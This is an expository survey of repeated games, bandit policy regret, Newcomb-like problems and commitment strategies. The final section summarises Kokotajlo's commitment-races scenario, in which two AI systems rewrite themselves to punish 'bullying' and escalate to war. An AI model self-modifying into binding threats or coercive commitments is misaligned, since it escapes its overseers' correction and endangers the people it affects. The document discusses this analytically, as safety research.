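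All of these results concern agents that use no chance after the first round. Fortnow and Whang show that if a machine can flip coins during play, its opponent may have no best response. Their example is a small machine that starts by laying heads. Each time the opponent lets it win by laying heads too, there is an even chance that it moves to a state in which it will lay heads forever. The opponent can't see whether this has happened, and if it lays tails too early, the machine switches to random play and holds it to an average of 0. An opponent that waits for ten rounds before laying tails averages 0.999 in the long run. Waiting one more round always improves the average, but an opponent that waits forever loses every round, so no strategy is optimal. The machine is still very poor at defending itself, because the opponent can get an average as close to 1 as it likes.

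A one-state machine that tosses a fair coin each round secures an average of 0 against an opponent of any size. Neyman calls the theory of zero-sum games trivial when the machines can randomise in this way. The exponential threshold therefore applies only to agents that may toss coins before the game but not during it.

An agent that randomizes only when choosing its machine is safe for a limited time. An opponent with unlimited memory can list all k-state machines that fit the play so far and always predict what the majority of them would do. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list, so with 20 states the opponent is wrong at most 197 times, however long the game lasts. According to Neyman and Spencer, *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) proves that if the number of rounds grows faster than k log k, an opponent with enough memory pushes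 the agent's average down to its pure security level. Neyman conjectured that if the number of rounds grows more slowly than k log k, the opponent gains nothing in the limit, but this was still unproved in 2008.

An agent with limited recall can resist its opponent for much longer. Neyman proves that if the agent remembers the last k rounds, even an unrestricted opponent gains almost nothing until the number of rounds is exponential in k. The agent can use the rounds it remembers to find its place in a very long random sequence that it drew before the game.

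### How many coin tosses the agent needs

Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if the game lasts n rounds and the agent has only (1 − γ)n random bits, or coin tosses, an opponent with unlimited computing power wins at least γ per round on average. An agent with 60 tosses for 100 rounds will therefore lose at least 40 in total. It can limit its loss to 40 by tossing a coin in each of the first 60 rounds and conceding the rest, so no other way of spreading the tosses does better.

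The opponent again follows the majority, this time among all the ways the agent's coins could have landed. If a fraction p of the remaining possibilities agree on the next action, the opponent wins 2p − 1 on average and learns −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about the coins. These always add up to at least 1. If the possibilities are evenly split, for instance, the opponent wins nothing on average but learns one bit. Over 100 rounds the total is at least 100, and since the opponent can learn at most 60 bits, it must win at least 40 on average.

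Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) extended the requirement to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium involves random play. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, they showed that the players need an amount of randomness proportional to the number of rounds. They measure randomness by entropy, which also covers biased coins. They credit Neyman and Okada with showing that the opponent's gain in such games is proportional to the randomness the agent lacks.

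The majority rule takes an enormous amount of computation because the opponent has to go through every way the coins could have landed. Budinich and Fortnow show that an opponent limited to polynomial time is much less dangerous if one-way functions exist. These functions can be computed quickly but not inverted quickly, and modern cryptography assumes they exist, although nobody has proved it. If they do, the agent can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time opponent can predict noticeably better than chance. Such an opponent gains almost nothing, even if it computes for much longer than the agent. Hubáček and colleagues prove that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent could reconstruct enough of the agent's hidden randomness to gain an advantage in any repeated two-player zero-sum game of this kind.

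A very small machine can't use this defence because it has to store the seed, and twenty states hold fewer than five bits. An agent with enough memory doesn't need randomness against a smaller opponent. Neyman proves that a player with substantially more than m log m states can repeat a fixed sequence, which it could publish in advance, and hold every machine with m states to an average payoff of nearly 0.

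An agent that tosses a fair coin also gives up any profit it could make from a weak opponent. It averages 0 even against an opponent that always lays heads, and any bias towards heads makes the agent exploitable.

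## A learner facing payoffs that react to its behaviour

Unlike the agent in matching pennies, the learner in a *bandit problem* (named after slot machines) doesn't know the payoffs before it plays. It chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options, and after each choice it sees only the payoff of the option it took. It is limited by not knowing the payoffs rather than by a shallow search or a small machine.

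Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, treat payoffs as losses between 0 and 1, which the learner tries to keep small. The opponent who sets the losses may have unlimited computing power. An *oblivious* opponent fixes the loss of every option in every round before the game starts. An *adaptive* opponent sets each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier choices. It could also write down its whole strategy beforehand by listing a loss for every possible history of choices.

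### Two kinds of regret

Learning theorists judge a learner by its *regret*, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single option. Against an oblivious opponent this comparison is simple, because the losses are the same whatever the learner does. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, gives each option a probability and lowers it when choosing that option leads to a large loss. Its regret over T rounds with k options is at most √(7Tk ln k), which for two options and 10,000 rounds is about 312, or 0.03 per round. This regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero.

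If the losses depend on the learner's past choices, there are two ways to make the comparison. Let x₁, x₂, … be the learner's choices, fₜ the loss in round t, and y the single option that makes the difference largest. Then, on average over the learner's coin tosses,

ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y),

policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret compares the learner with a player who plays y while the opponent keeps reacting to the learner's actual choices, which could never happen in a real game. Policy regret compares the learner with a player who plays y from the start and faces the opponent's reactions to y.

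*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) uses an example with gains instead of losses to show how misleading ordinary regret can be. If a player's last two choices were the same, repeating that choice earns ½ and changing it earns 1. If they differed, any choice earns nothing. Always taking the same option earns ½ per round, and no sequence earns more in the long run, because a gain of 1 is always followed by a 0. But this player's ordinary regret is also ½ per round, because changing in any given round would have earned 1 instead of ½. A player who alternates between two options earns nothing but has no ordinary regret, because no single change would have helped.

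### A first choice that decides every later loss

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Any learner picks some option y in the first round with a probability p above zero. The opponent sets every loss in the first round to 0. From the second round on, it sets every loss to 1 if the learner's first choice was y, and to 0 otherwise.

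The learner falls into the trap with probability p and then loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds, so its expected loss is p(T − 1). A learner that always played a different option would have lost nothing. The policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With two options, a fair coin for the first choice and 1,001 rounds, the policy regret is 500. The ordinary regret is zero, because all the options give the same loss in every round.

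Randomizing helps the learner only a little. With k options, the learner must pick at least one of them in the first round with probability 1/k or more, and an opponent that knows the learner's probabilities can make that option the trap. An opponent that doesn't know them can choose the trap at random, and every learner then loses (T − 1)/k on average. If "defeat" means causing policy regret that grows in proportion to T, this one randomized strategy defeats every learner on average. A fixed trap doesn't, because a learner that opens with another option loses nothing.

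The opponent doesn't have to look ahead. It could be an automaton with three states, one for the first round, one for a learner that chose the trap and one for a learner that didn't. The learner loses because its first choice is irreversible and it has no information when choosing. An opponent that gave every option a loss of 1 in every round would cause a greater total loss, but the learner would have no regret, because no other choices would have gone better.

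A cleverer opponent can exploit a particular algorithm. EXP3's probabilities depend only on what it has chosen and observed, so an opponent that knows the algorithm can compute them. If the opponent sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to give it, EXP3 drifts towards choosing uniformly, where it loses ½ per round if there are two options. A player who stuck to one option would lose less and less per round, because EXP3, given that player's history, would choose that option with lower and lower probability, and the opponent would set its loss to match.

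### What a bound on the opponent's memory restores

The trap works only because the opponent never forgets the learner's first choice. An opponent with memory m sets each round's losses using only the learner's current choice and the m choices before it. This restriction rules out even the three-state automaton, which has few states but remembers the first choice indefinitely.

Against an opponent that remembers only the learner's last m choices, the learner can use an ordinary bandit algorithm such as EXP3 and repeat each choice for a batch of τ rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current option, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always played that option. The learner passes the batch's average loss to the algorithm as if it were the loss from a single round.

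If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

provided that τ is larger than m. The first term is the cost of learning from only T/τ batches. The second covers the m misleading rounds at the start of each batch, and the third any incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. For an algorithm like EXP3, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3), and the policy regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3).

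For two options, a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one choice, the batches are 47 rounds long and the bound is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. EXP3's bound on ordinary regret for the same number of rounds is about 3,100. The learner doesn't need to know how many rounds the opponent remembers, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the number is 47 or more.

A learner can also have low policy regret and still do badly in some games. Suppose that the opponent in matching pennies always lays the opposite of the learner's last penny. A learner that always lays heads or always lays tails loses every round after the first. A learner that loses every round therefore has almost no policy regret, even though alternating between heads and tails would win every round after the first.

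Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that it can't be improved even in a simple case with memory one. In that case, the opponent fixes the losses of all options in advance but adds a further loss each time the learner changes option. The paper makes the losses of two options drift together, so the learner must switch between them to find out which is better. If one option is better by about T^(−1/3) per round, identifying it takes about T^(2/3) switches. A learner that makes these switches loses about T^(2/3) from switching, and one that doesn't loses about T^(−1/3) in each of T rounds, which also adds up to about T^(2/3).

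Their proof allowed losses outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, kept losses within that range, but their lower bound was smaller by a factor of log T. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found that the exact rate for a fixed number of options is T^(2/3) divided by (log T)^(2/3), up to a constant factor. Plain batches therefore fall slightly short of the best possible rate. Gan's learner does better by switching at random times within each batch and giving more weight to the losses it sees just before and after a switch.

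Restrictions other than a memory bound also work. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the opponent remember everything but caps the total size of its reactions at about √T. The first-choice trap exceeds this cap because it changes the loss by 1 in every later round. The 2018 paper on repeated games shows that policy regret also stays low when both players use algorithms that have low ordinary regret and respond only slightly to the other's last few moves. EXP3 is one such algorithm, so two EXP3 learners do not trap each other.

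### Friends, foes and the agent's private strategy

The opponents discussed so far react to the learner's past actions. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) studies an environment that reacts to the agent's mixed strategy, as if it had spied on the agent before the game. A single number determines whether the environment uses this knowledge to help or harm the agent, and how strongly.

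The game has one round. The agent chooses an action x, the environment chooses z, and the agent receives U(x, z). Each side has a default mixed strategy Q and may move to a different one, P, at a cost. Both sides act on the same objective:

J = E[U(x, z)] − (1/α) D(P(x) ‖ Q(x)) − (1/β) D(P(z) ‖ Q(z)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) under P. It is zero if P equals Q and grows as they become more different. The agent chooses its strategy to maximize J, and a larger α reduces the penalty for leaving its default. The environment also maximizes J if β is positive, which makes it a friend, and minimizes J if β is negative, which makes it a foe. The larger the size of β, the further the environment can move from its default, and at β = 0 it doesn't react. If α and −β both grow without limit, the penalties vanish and the game becomes the zero-sum game of the minimax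 theorem.

The environment's best reply to a given strategy of the agent is to multiply the default probability of each z by exp(β U(z)) and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Here U(z) is the agent's average payoff if the environment chooses z.

In the first experiment, a bandit with two arms hides a reward of 1 behind one of them. By default, it uses the first arm 40 per cent of the time. Ortega and Legg compared an agent that tosses a fair coin for 1,000 rounds with one that pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. The formula gives these average rewards:

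| Bandit | β | Fair coin | First arm only | Second arm only | 500 pulls of each, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Both agents pull each arm about half the time, so they differ only in how predictable they are. The best strategy against the indifferent and friendly bandits is to pull the second arm every time. Against the two adversarial bandits, the agent has to mix its pulls between the arms, and no strategy averages more than about 0.51, hardly better than the coin.

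The second experiment used four arms whose payoffs followed bell curves, and the arm with the highest average payoff also had the smallest spread. Ortega and Legg gave the agent a high α of 30 and varied β from −3 to 3. With β near zero, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest average. Against a foe, it divided its pulls among the arms, because the bandit lowered the payoffs of whichever arms the agent favoured. With a friend, it settled on one arm, but as β increased, this became an arm with a wide spread and a lower average. Doubling the spread of a bell curve cuts the penalty for shifting it by a given amount to a quarter, so a friendly bandit incurs a smaller penalty for improving a variable arm than for improving a steady one.

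In the third experiment, the agent chose a straight line to divide 25 points into two classes, and the environment chose the labels. When the agent's strategy was fixed, a mild foe (β = −0.1) moved one class towards the dividing line, and a stronger one (β = −1) flipped nearly all the labels. An agent that could respond did much better against the stronger foe by slightly randomizing its line. With a friend, it chose a sharp line that matched nearly all the labels.

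An agent that misjudges β will choose badly even in a friendly environment, because hedging gives up payoff that the environment would have helped it get. Ortega and Legg suggest testing whether an environment reacts by checking whether its choices still depend on the agent's strategy once the agent's action is known. But using the model to learn β over many rounds requires further assumptions, such as a constant β.

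### Learners that judge actions instead of policies

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, asked what happens to such value-based learners if the payoff of an action also depends on the policy that produced it. In their example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on a few random days, other drivers behave as usual, and caution looks worthwhile. But if everyone knows the car is always careful, other drivers cut it off, and some of the benefit disappears.

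Their answer depends on ratifiability, a concept from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might take is a best action, given that the agent has this policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the best-looking action, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. On any other policy, it would eventually notice a better action and move towards it.

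In Newcomb's problem, this leads the learner away from the best policy. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains 5. A predictor who knows the agent's policy puts 10 in the opaque box with probability q, where q is the agent's probability of taking that box alone. Taking one box then earns 10q on average, and taking both earns 10q + 5. Taking both earns 5 more for any given q, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which earns 5. Taking one box every time earns 10. A learner that stops exploring may stay with one box, but only because it no longer tries the alternative.

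A learner may also never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent has to be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death can predict the agent's policy and chooses a city with the same probabilities. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner can never do this, because it takes the best-looking action except for a small probability ε of exploring. It goes to one city nearly every time, finds Death there and eventually switches to the other. With ε at 0.01, it averages about 0.2.

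A softmax learner can do better, because it gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo has a payoff of 5, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they constructed a problem with three actions in which such a learner provably never settles on a policy, because its estimates push it away from the only ratifiable one whenever it comes close.

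They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss costs 10, a win earns 1 and the opponent plays with the same probabilities as the learner. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, the best possible result. But once the learner mostly plays rock, paper looks better, then scissors, then rock again. In their simulations, the learner kept cycling, and an ε-greedy learner's cycles grew longer and longer.

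A learner can avoid these failures even when the environment depends on its policy. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response, every ratifiable policy guarantees the value of the game, so a learner that settles on a policy has found an optimal strategy. Learners that assign values to whole policies also avoid the mistake in Newcomb's problem, because the policy of taking one box earns more. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff over a set of possible environments. The paper reports that the agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, although the implementation handles only small problems in which the situation never changes between rounds.

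### Seeing actions and seeing policies

The first-choice trap, the attack on EXP3 and the switching charges all need an opponent that sees the agent's past actions. Ortega and Legg's environment and the predictors in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus need access to the agent's policy, and they could react to it in the first round. None of them knows the result of the agent's coin flip in the current round, so randomizing still protects the agent in Death in Damascus, as it does in matching pennies.

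The distinction becomes less sharp over many rounds, because an opponent that sees enough actions can estimate the probabilities behind them if the learner changes its policy slowly. An opponent that knows the algorithm can sometimes compute those probabilities exactly, as in the attack on EXP3.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to opponents that see the learner's policies. The learner plays many episodes of a game with changing situations, and the opponent responds to its policies from past episodes and the current one, as if the learner had announced each policy in advance. The learner again cannot guarantee sublinear policy regret if the opponent has unlimited memory, but here bounding the memory is not enough. If the opponent's response rule can change between episodes, the number of episodes the learner needs may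 grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Even if the rule is fixed, the learner may have to try an enormous number of policies one by one. A game with two actions, ten situations and ten moves per episode has 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies. The learner can then use what it learns about one policy to judge similar ones, and its policy regret grows only as √T. Regret grows faster, as T^(2/3), in the switching problem, where losses may change arbitrarily from round to round and old observations become outdated.

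*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same √T rate for a learner that sees only part of the situation, and proves that no algorithm can improve on it. This result also requires the opponent to follow a fixed response rule that varies smoothly with the learner's policy. It extends to opponents that never completely forget old policies, as long as the influence of those policies fades geometrically. This condition excludes an opponent that punishes a first choice forever.

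## Committing first against an opponent who thinks further

A predictable agent loses at matching pennies, but it can benefit from being predictable in games that are not zero-sum. This is because some outcomes in those games are bad for both sides, and an opponent that looks further ahead will avoid them.

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each either swerves or drives straight. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

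| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the agent throws its steering wheel out of the window while the opponent is watching. An opponent that predicts the agent perfectly knows it will get −1 if it swerves and −10 if it drives straight, so it swerves, and the agent gets 1, its highest possible payoff. Thinking further ahead doesn't help the opponent, because it only confirms that driving straight means a crash. A driver who hadn't noticed the missing wheel, or couldn't work out what it meant, would be more dangerous to the agent.

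The agent doesn't need to look ahead at all. In a game of chicken, a program whose only instruction is "drive straight" works as well as removing the steering wheel, if the opponent can read the program. But the commitment must be irreversible, and the opponent must learn of it reliably before choosing. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit both conditions to the economist Thomas Schelling.

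The opponent doesn't have to be certain that the agent will drive straight in order to swerve. If it thinks the probability is p, swerving earns it −p on average and driving straight earns 1 − 11p, so it swerves once p exceeds 1/10. If neither driver can commit, the game has an *equilibrium* (a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other) in which each drives straight one time in ten. They then crash in one game out of a hundred on average, and each earns an average of −0.1.

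The agent's commitment works because the opponent cares about its own payoff. An opponent that wanted only to hurt the agent would accept the crash. The game would then be zero-sum in the agent's payoffs, and the most the agent could guarantee itself would be −1, by swerving.

### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, found a similar effect in repeated games. Their agent is a finite automaton, as in the earlier section on matching pennies, and its opponent can use any strategy. The automaton must be *connected*, meaning that the opponent's actions can move it from any state to any other. They proved that the opponent then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such automaton.

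The opponent can experiment until it knows how the machine behaves, then steer it into the cycle of states that gives the opponent the highest average payoff. Because the machine is connected, the opponent can still reach this cycle after any experiment. Any payoff it loses while experimenting does not affect its long-run average.

But a dominant strategy also makes the opponent predictable. The agent knows the opponent will learn whatever machine it faces and play a best response, so the agent can pick the machine whose best response suits the agent. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail by the weaker player.

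The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the agent can gain. Fortnow and Whang use a version in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Suppose that the agent uses this four-state machine, starting in state 1:

| State | Agent's action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
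|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | defects | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | defects | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | defects | 1 | 3 |

An opponent that always cooperates earns alternately 3 and 0, averaging 1.5, while the agent averages 3.5. If the opponent defects in state 1, it earns 4 but must then cooperate twice, earning 0 each time, to return the machine to state 1, so it averages 1.33. Defecting in state 2 and then returning averages 1, as does always defecting. The unlimited opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the four-state machine defects every second round. Larger machines that cooperate just over a third of the time can raise the agent's average to almost 3.67 and leave the opponent with barely more than the 1 it could get by always defecting.

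The opponent could prevent this if it could commit first. If the agent knew that the opponent would defect forever after the agent's first defection, the agent would do best with a machine that always cooperates, and both would earn 3. But the opponent's strategy isn't dominant, because against the four-state machine it averages only 1 instead of 1.5. An opponent that always adapts to the machine it faces can't make such a threat.

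In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response to the agent's machine is also the response that leaves the agent with the least, so the agent can't find a machine for which giving in would benefit them both. Gilboa and Samet proved that in repeated zero-sum games the opponent can push the agent's long-run average payoff down to its pure security level, even if the machine is not connected. Once the opponent can predict the agent's next action, it can hold the agent to this level in every state of the machine, so the agent can't use any state to punish the opponent.

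### Vengeful machines and secret sequences

Gilboa and Samet needed connected machines to exclude what Fortnow and Whang call vengeful strategies, which may punish the opponent forever for an early action. One machine might defect forever if the opponent opens by defecting, and another might do so if the opponent opens by cooperating. No opening is best against both, so no strategy is dominant. This is the same first-choice trap as in the bandit problem.

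Fortnow and Whang allow machines that punish a move forever, but they judge the opponent by a weaker standard. They compare its strategy only with strategies that would have made the same moves in some finite number of opening rounds, so early mistakes don't count against it. By this standard, a single computable strategy is eventually best against every finite automaton. It first steers the machine into a connected group of states that the machine can't leave, then learns how the machine behaves there, as Gilboa and Samet's opponent would.

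The opponent may need a very long time to learn how the machine plays. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until the opponent has played a secret sequence of actions. After that, it cooperates for as long as the opponent defects, which earns the opponent 4 per round. If the opponent cooperates, the machine goes back to defecting until the opponent plays the sequence again.

A machine with 21 states can wait for a sequence of 20 actions, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such sequences. Each round completes at most one sequence that the opponent hasn't yet tried. So for any fixed strategy, some sequence takes the opponent more than a million rounds to complete, and it earns at most 1 per round until then. Each additional state doubles the wait. Lookahead can't speed up the search, because the opponent learns nothing about the other sequences when one fails. An opponent that could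 inspect the machine would need only 20 rounds.

The example proves how slow learning can be, but the agent would do badly with this machine in the long run because it earns 0 in every round once the opponent finds the sequence. A machine that then cooperated only with a cooperating opponent would earn 3 per round, although both players would still miss the benefits of cooperation during the search.

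### A program with no computable near-best reply

Fortnow and Whang prove a stronger result for agents that can run any polynomial-time program. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they construct a program against which the opponent could in principle average 4, but no program that the opponent might use averages more than 2.5. The agent's program works like this:

1. It plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before.
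2. For each phase, it picks a program from a list of all programs, one of the opponent's earlier moves, and a number of computing steps.
3. It checks whether the listed program, given the play up to that point, would have produced that move in exactly that number of steps.
4. If so, it defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates for the whole phase.

If the opponent follows a program, that program is on the list, and the agent will catch it infinitely often. Each time, the opponent earns at most 1 per round for a phase about as long as all the earlier play. Even if it had averaged 4 until then, its average falls to about 2.5.

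To escape, the opponent would have to play the opposite of the listed program's move each time the agent is going to check. It could defect in all other rounds and average 4. But this requires solving the halting problem, so, as in Rabin's game, the best reply exists but no program can carry it out. Here, though, the agent gains little from this, because it earns 0 whenever it cooperates with a defector.

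### When the opponent may misread the commitment

Economists call the advantage of moving first *Stackelberg leadership*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described in 1934 how a firm can gain by fixing its output before its rival does. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that this advantage disappears if the second player might misread the first player's move, even very rarely. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. In the version below, the agent moves first and either expands or holds back, and the opponent yields or resists:

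| | Opponent yields | Opponent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Agent holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the agent holds back, because this earns it 1 more whatever the opponent does. The opponent resists, and both get 4. If the agent instead expands first and the opponent sees it, the opponent yields, because yielding earns it 2 and resisting earns it 1. The agent then gets 5.

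Suppose the opponent sees only a report of the agent's move, which is right 99 per cent of the time. If the opponent is certain the agent expands, it will treat any report of holding back as a mistake and yield anyway. The agent would then do better to hold back and get 6, so the opponent's belief would be wrong. If the opponent is certain the agent holds back, it will resist whatever the report, and the agent can do no better than hold back. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium therefore gives both 4, the same as if the agent had not moved first.

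Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Suppose the agent expands 99 per cent of the time. A report that it held back is then equally likely to be true or false, since 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. After such a report, the opponent earns 2.5 on average whether it yields or resists, so it can choose at random. If it yields 49 per cent of the time after this report, and always after a report of expansion, the agent earns about 4.99 from either move. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy, and the agent keeps almost all the advantage of moving first.

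Turocy calculated that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. But the game also has a third equilibrium, in which the agent hardly ever expands, so we also need to explain which equilibrium the players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players select an equilibrium, and the combined theory favours the equilibrium close to full commitment.

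Huck and Müller ran an experiment on this dispute with students in Berlin, using nearly the same incentives. When reports were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the number of first movers who expanded rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 per cent errors, it rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and in a separate ten-round session from 3 to 9 of 11. Bagwell's equilibrium requires second movers to ignore the report, but they resisted after only 16 of 212 reports of expansion. They treated the reports as true, and the first movers learned to rely on this.

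The experiment was small, and other models of learning are less favourable to commitment. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment*, compared several ways for players to adapt over time in Bagwell's example. Only one always led to the outcome with commitment, and in typical cases play ended with the agent holding back and the opponent resisting. *The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a result like Bagwell's for an opponent that must pay a small cost to see the agent's move. An opponent that is already certain of the move won't pay to see it, so in equilibrium the payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. In these games, unlike Chicken with a perfectly visible wheel, the agent may do better against an opponent that reasons less.

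In Chicken, by contrast, slight noise doesn't destroy the outcome in which the agent drives straight and the opponent swerves. Bagwell showed that, with such noise, the equilibria without randomization are the same as when both players move at once, provided the second player always has a single best response. In Chicken, these include both that outcome and the reverse, in which the agent swerves and the opponent drives straight. An opponent that firmly expects the agent to swerve will dismiss a report of a missing steering wheel as an error, and if the wheel really is missing, the cars crash.

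An agent that commits to an optimal mixed strategy in a zero-sum game secures the value of the game even if the opponent misreads the probabilities, but it gains nothing by publishing them. In other games, an agent can earn more by visibly committing to a mixed strategy than to a single action. In Bagwell's example, the agent could commit to expanding with probability just over ½ and hide the result of the draw. The opponent would still do best to yield, and the agent would average almost 5.5, compared with 5 if it committed to expanding for certain.

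### A chooser that can simulate its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually has more computing power than the chooser. In a version called *agent simulates predictor*, the chooser has more. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the transparent box holds $1,000. The chooser simulates the predictor to find out whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't simulate the chooser, but it can work this out by general reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser gets $1,000, but it might have got $1,000,000 if it had been unable to simulate the predictor.

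The limited player here is the predictor, and its decision works as a commitment because the chooser treats it as settled and adapts to it. But extra computing power doesn't always hurt the player that has it in this way. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, works through two cases in which both programs decide by searching for proofs. One program uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and can search proofs of any length. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable, but it can search only proofs up to a certain length. The chooser looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

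If the chooser has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor will fill the box exactly when the chooser takes only that box, so it takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor has the stronger axioms, the chooser can still follow the predictor's limited search step by step, but can't prove that its conclusions are reliable, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A comment on the post points out that taking both may be right here, because the chooser has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

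An agent that adapts to what has already happened can also lose money outside Newcomb's problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a wealthy trading program and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day, but will do so only if quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, *causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program had a fixed policy of refusing, the researcher would never release the virus. That policy costs nothing against an accurate predictor, but it costs at least $150 million if the researcher wrongly expects the program to pay.

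### Commitment races

If both players understand the value of committing first, each has a reason to commit before the other. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described how this could go wrong between agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they make threats they expect to work, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, however those threats came about.

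Who commits first in such a race depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent gives in to the commitments it has learned about before making its own, so thinking longer about the other side can put it at a disadvantage. In a game of chicken, for example, it might discover by simulating the other driver that they have already thrown out their steering wheel. An agent that expects others to study it therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

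Two players that commit without knowing about each other are effectively playing the simultaneous version of the game. With the Chicken payoffs above, committing blindly is the better choice only if the other player does the same less than one time in ten. If both commit, each gets −10. Committing early helps if the other player is still free to choose and will learn of the commitment in time, but an agent that refuses to look can't check either condition.

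Kokotajlo's main example involves two AI systems that have each rewritten themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same share of the most it could have got. Suppose the second player can get at most 100, which leaves 50 for the first, each further unit for the first takes two from the second, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is 50 and 100, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 67 each. If each player is bound to the solution that favours it, they demand 67 and 100, which can't both be met. Kokotajlo imagines such systems meeting years later and ending up at war.

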